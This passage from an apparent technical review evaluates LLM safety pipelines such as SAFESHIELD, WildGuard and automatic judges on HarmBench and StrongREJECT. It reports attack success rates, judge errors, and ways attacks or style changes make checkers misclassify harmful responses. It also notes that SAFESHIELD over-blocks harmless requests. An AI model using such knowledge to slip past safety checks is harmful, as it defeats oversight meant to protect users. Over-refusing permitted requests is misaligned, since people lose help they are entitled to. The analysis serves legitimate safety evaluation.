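Another way to measure a check's effect is to remove it, as Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary did in October 2026 with *SAFESHIELD*, a safety system for small language models. The system checks the request, classifies the user's intent, looks up relevant documents and checks the response. If the response fails, the system blocks it and substitutes a safe alternative, with no correction step. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has safety training, and the test used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench.

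| Configuration | Attack success rate (%) | Successful attacks | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.25 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Without input check | 6.75 | 27 | 4.01 |
| Without output check | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Without either check | 16.5 | 66 | 2.44 |
| Base model alone | 15.75 | 63 | 2.47 |

On these requests, the input check reduced successful attacks to one, and adding the output check made no difference. Without the input check, the output check reduced successful attacks from 66 to 27, so it was useful but less effective than the input check.

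Zhou and colleagues explain that HarmBench mainly tests harmful requests, so the harm is visible before the base model writes anything. Such a test can show whether an output check is a useful backup, but it provides little evidence about cases where only the response reveals the harm. For example, if the landlord had asked for "a firm message about the rent" and the base model had written the threat anyway, an input check would have had nothing to flag.

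The same paper also tested the full system on harder cases, using 600 scenarios built partly from existing benchmarks. The system handled 83% correctly. It did worst on the 120 scenarios about output safety, at 70%, compared with 81% for harmful and adversarial requests. Many of the output scenarios required a judgment about values, such as whether a comparison between social groups was acceptable.

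SAFESHIELD also blocked harmless requests. On 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from another dataset, it blocked 88% of the harmful ones and allowed 89.5% of the harmless ones. The base model alone blocked 69% and allowed 98.5%, so SAFESHIELD blocked 38 more harmful requests and 18 more harmless ones. The HarmBench results don't reflect this increase in blocked harmless requests.

### Crediting a pipeline with the model's own refusals

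The base model alone resisted about 84% of the HarmBench attacks. A pipeline's score combines the model's own refusals with the effect of the added checks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by putting the guard model WildGuard in front of two models that accept images and text, then counting the guard's refusals separately from the models' own.

With disguised requests, the guard produced 41% to 45% of the refusals. When the harmful text was in an image, which WildGuard cannot read, every refusal came from the model. When the evaluators gave the guard the original request instead of the disguised one, its share rose to 99%. A real guard would not have the original request, but the researchers found that several released test programs supply it by default. With that request, ECSO, a method in which a model checks its own response, appeared to reduce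 attack success by 63 points in its best case. When it read only what an attacker would really send, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant.

WildGuard checked requests rather than responses in this study, but the same problem applies to post-hoc pipelines. If the base model is safety-trained, many of its responses are already refusals when they reach the checker. IBM's comparison largely avoids this problem because its base models had no safety training.

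### Errors in automatic judges

HarmBench and StrongREJECT both rely on models to grade responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared such judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier, with 6,642 human labels. The responses came from four open models under five attacks, all based on 100 HarmBench requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance.

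This result is less damning than it sounds, because the study measures accuracy on difficult cases. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT's judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that every judge gets right. It is unclear how often the StrongREJECT judge itself was wrong, because the paper's percentages contradict its counts. The counts imply that people considered only 22% of the flagged responses harmful, which fits the paper's statement that higher harm ratings were rarer. But some of the attacks tried thousands of variations, which gave them many chances to produce a false alarm, so the error rate should be lower when a pipeline gives one response to each request.

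Repeated attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. The Best-of-N attack samples many responses and keeps one that a judge labels harmful. It appeared to be the most successful attack against one model, but was the least successful after Schwinn and colleagues adjusted for false alarms. A pipeline that retries until its checker accepts a rewrite also selects for the judge's mistakes, but in the opposite direction, because it keeps responses judged safe.

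Judges' sensitivity to style is a particular problem when testing correctors, because a corrector changes the tone of a response as well as its content. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. Schwinn and colleagues also cite a study in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. If a corrector added an apology to the start of the landlord's message but kept the threat, a judge might rate the message more favorably because of the apology.

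The wording of the judge's prompt also affects how many responses are judged harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same HarmBench responses using 12 differently worded prompts that shared one definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the variation came from small changes in wording rather than from asking the judge to reason differently. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which wording was most accurate.

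The safest and least safe of the six models in that study kept their ranks under every prompt, while those in the middle often changed order. Large differences within a single paper are therefore more reliable than small ones or comparisons between papers. SAFESHIELD's drop from 16.5% to 0.25% would probably still appear with a different judge, although the paper does not name the one it used. The difference between w2s-aligner and ethical-aligner on StrongREJECT might disappear.

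The subject of the request also matters. Zhang found that the harmful share could change by 39.6 points for HarmBench's copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the set, but did not change at all for harassment. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A judge might therefore notice a violent threat to the tenant but miss bad advice about how to evict him.

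### When the scorer resembles the checker

If the same model is both the checker and the judge, it will miss the same harmful responses in both roles. In the earlier worked example, 73 harmful responses remained, and the checker had missed 66 of them. Used as the judge, the same checker would report at most the other 7, apart from false alarms. Xiao links problems like this to incorporation bias, a medical testing term for when a test helps set the standard used to assess it. ReSA and WaltzRL both have a milder version of the problem, because the guard models that shaped their training also scored their results.

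Using a different model from the same family may not be enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. In IBM's comparison, two of the three language-model judges were Llama models, so together they could decide any majority vote, including votes on the Llama base model's answers.

It is less clear whether judges are biased towards their own safety decisions in particular. *ADVERSA* (2026) compared models' scores for their own responses with their scores for other models' responses, but 15 conversations were too few to show a reliable difference.

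Larger panels and better models do not reliably prevent judges from making the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. One judge's accuracy was 0.54 overall but 0.17 on cases that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the two figures would have been about the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that errors remained correlated when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher tier of model. Human labels on a sample of final responses, including ones the checker had passed, would reveal these mistakes.

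### Adapting users and harmless requests

The requests in HarmBench and StrongREJECT are fixed, as were the attacks in IBM's comparison, but a determined user can read each reply and try again. A corrector may even help that user, because an oddly polite reply suggests that the checker flagged the original. In the tests by Eiras and colleagues, attacks that altered the response made some judges classify every harmful response as safe. Many checkers are the same kind of model as these judges, so they may have the same weakness. SAFESHIELD blocked 104 of 107 handwritten variations on harmful requests, but the researchers wrote the variations themselves and describe the test as diagnostic, not as a guarantee of coverage. Scores on fixed requests are therefore weak evidence of how a pipeline would hold up against someone who keeps adjusting their attack.

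IBM's comparison also does not test over-refusal end to end. XSTest includes many harmless requests, but the language-model judges scored only harm, and the reward models gave general scores that do not distinguish refusals from other faults. Ethical-aligner's harm scores could be low partly because it removed useful answers, since it rewrote nearly every safe response in the detection tests.

This omission favours always-on correction, because the StrongREJECT results don't measure the benefit of granite-aligner leaving harmless answers alone. Rewriting can still improve harmless answers. On TruthfulQA, where most questions are innocuous, the reward models preferred w2s-aligner's version 79% of the time and ethical-aligner's only 17%. But the originals came from models without chat training, whose answers are easy to improve. With a modern chat model, more of the answers would already be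 good, so an always-on corrector could do more harm.
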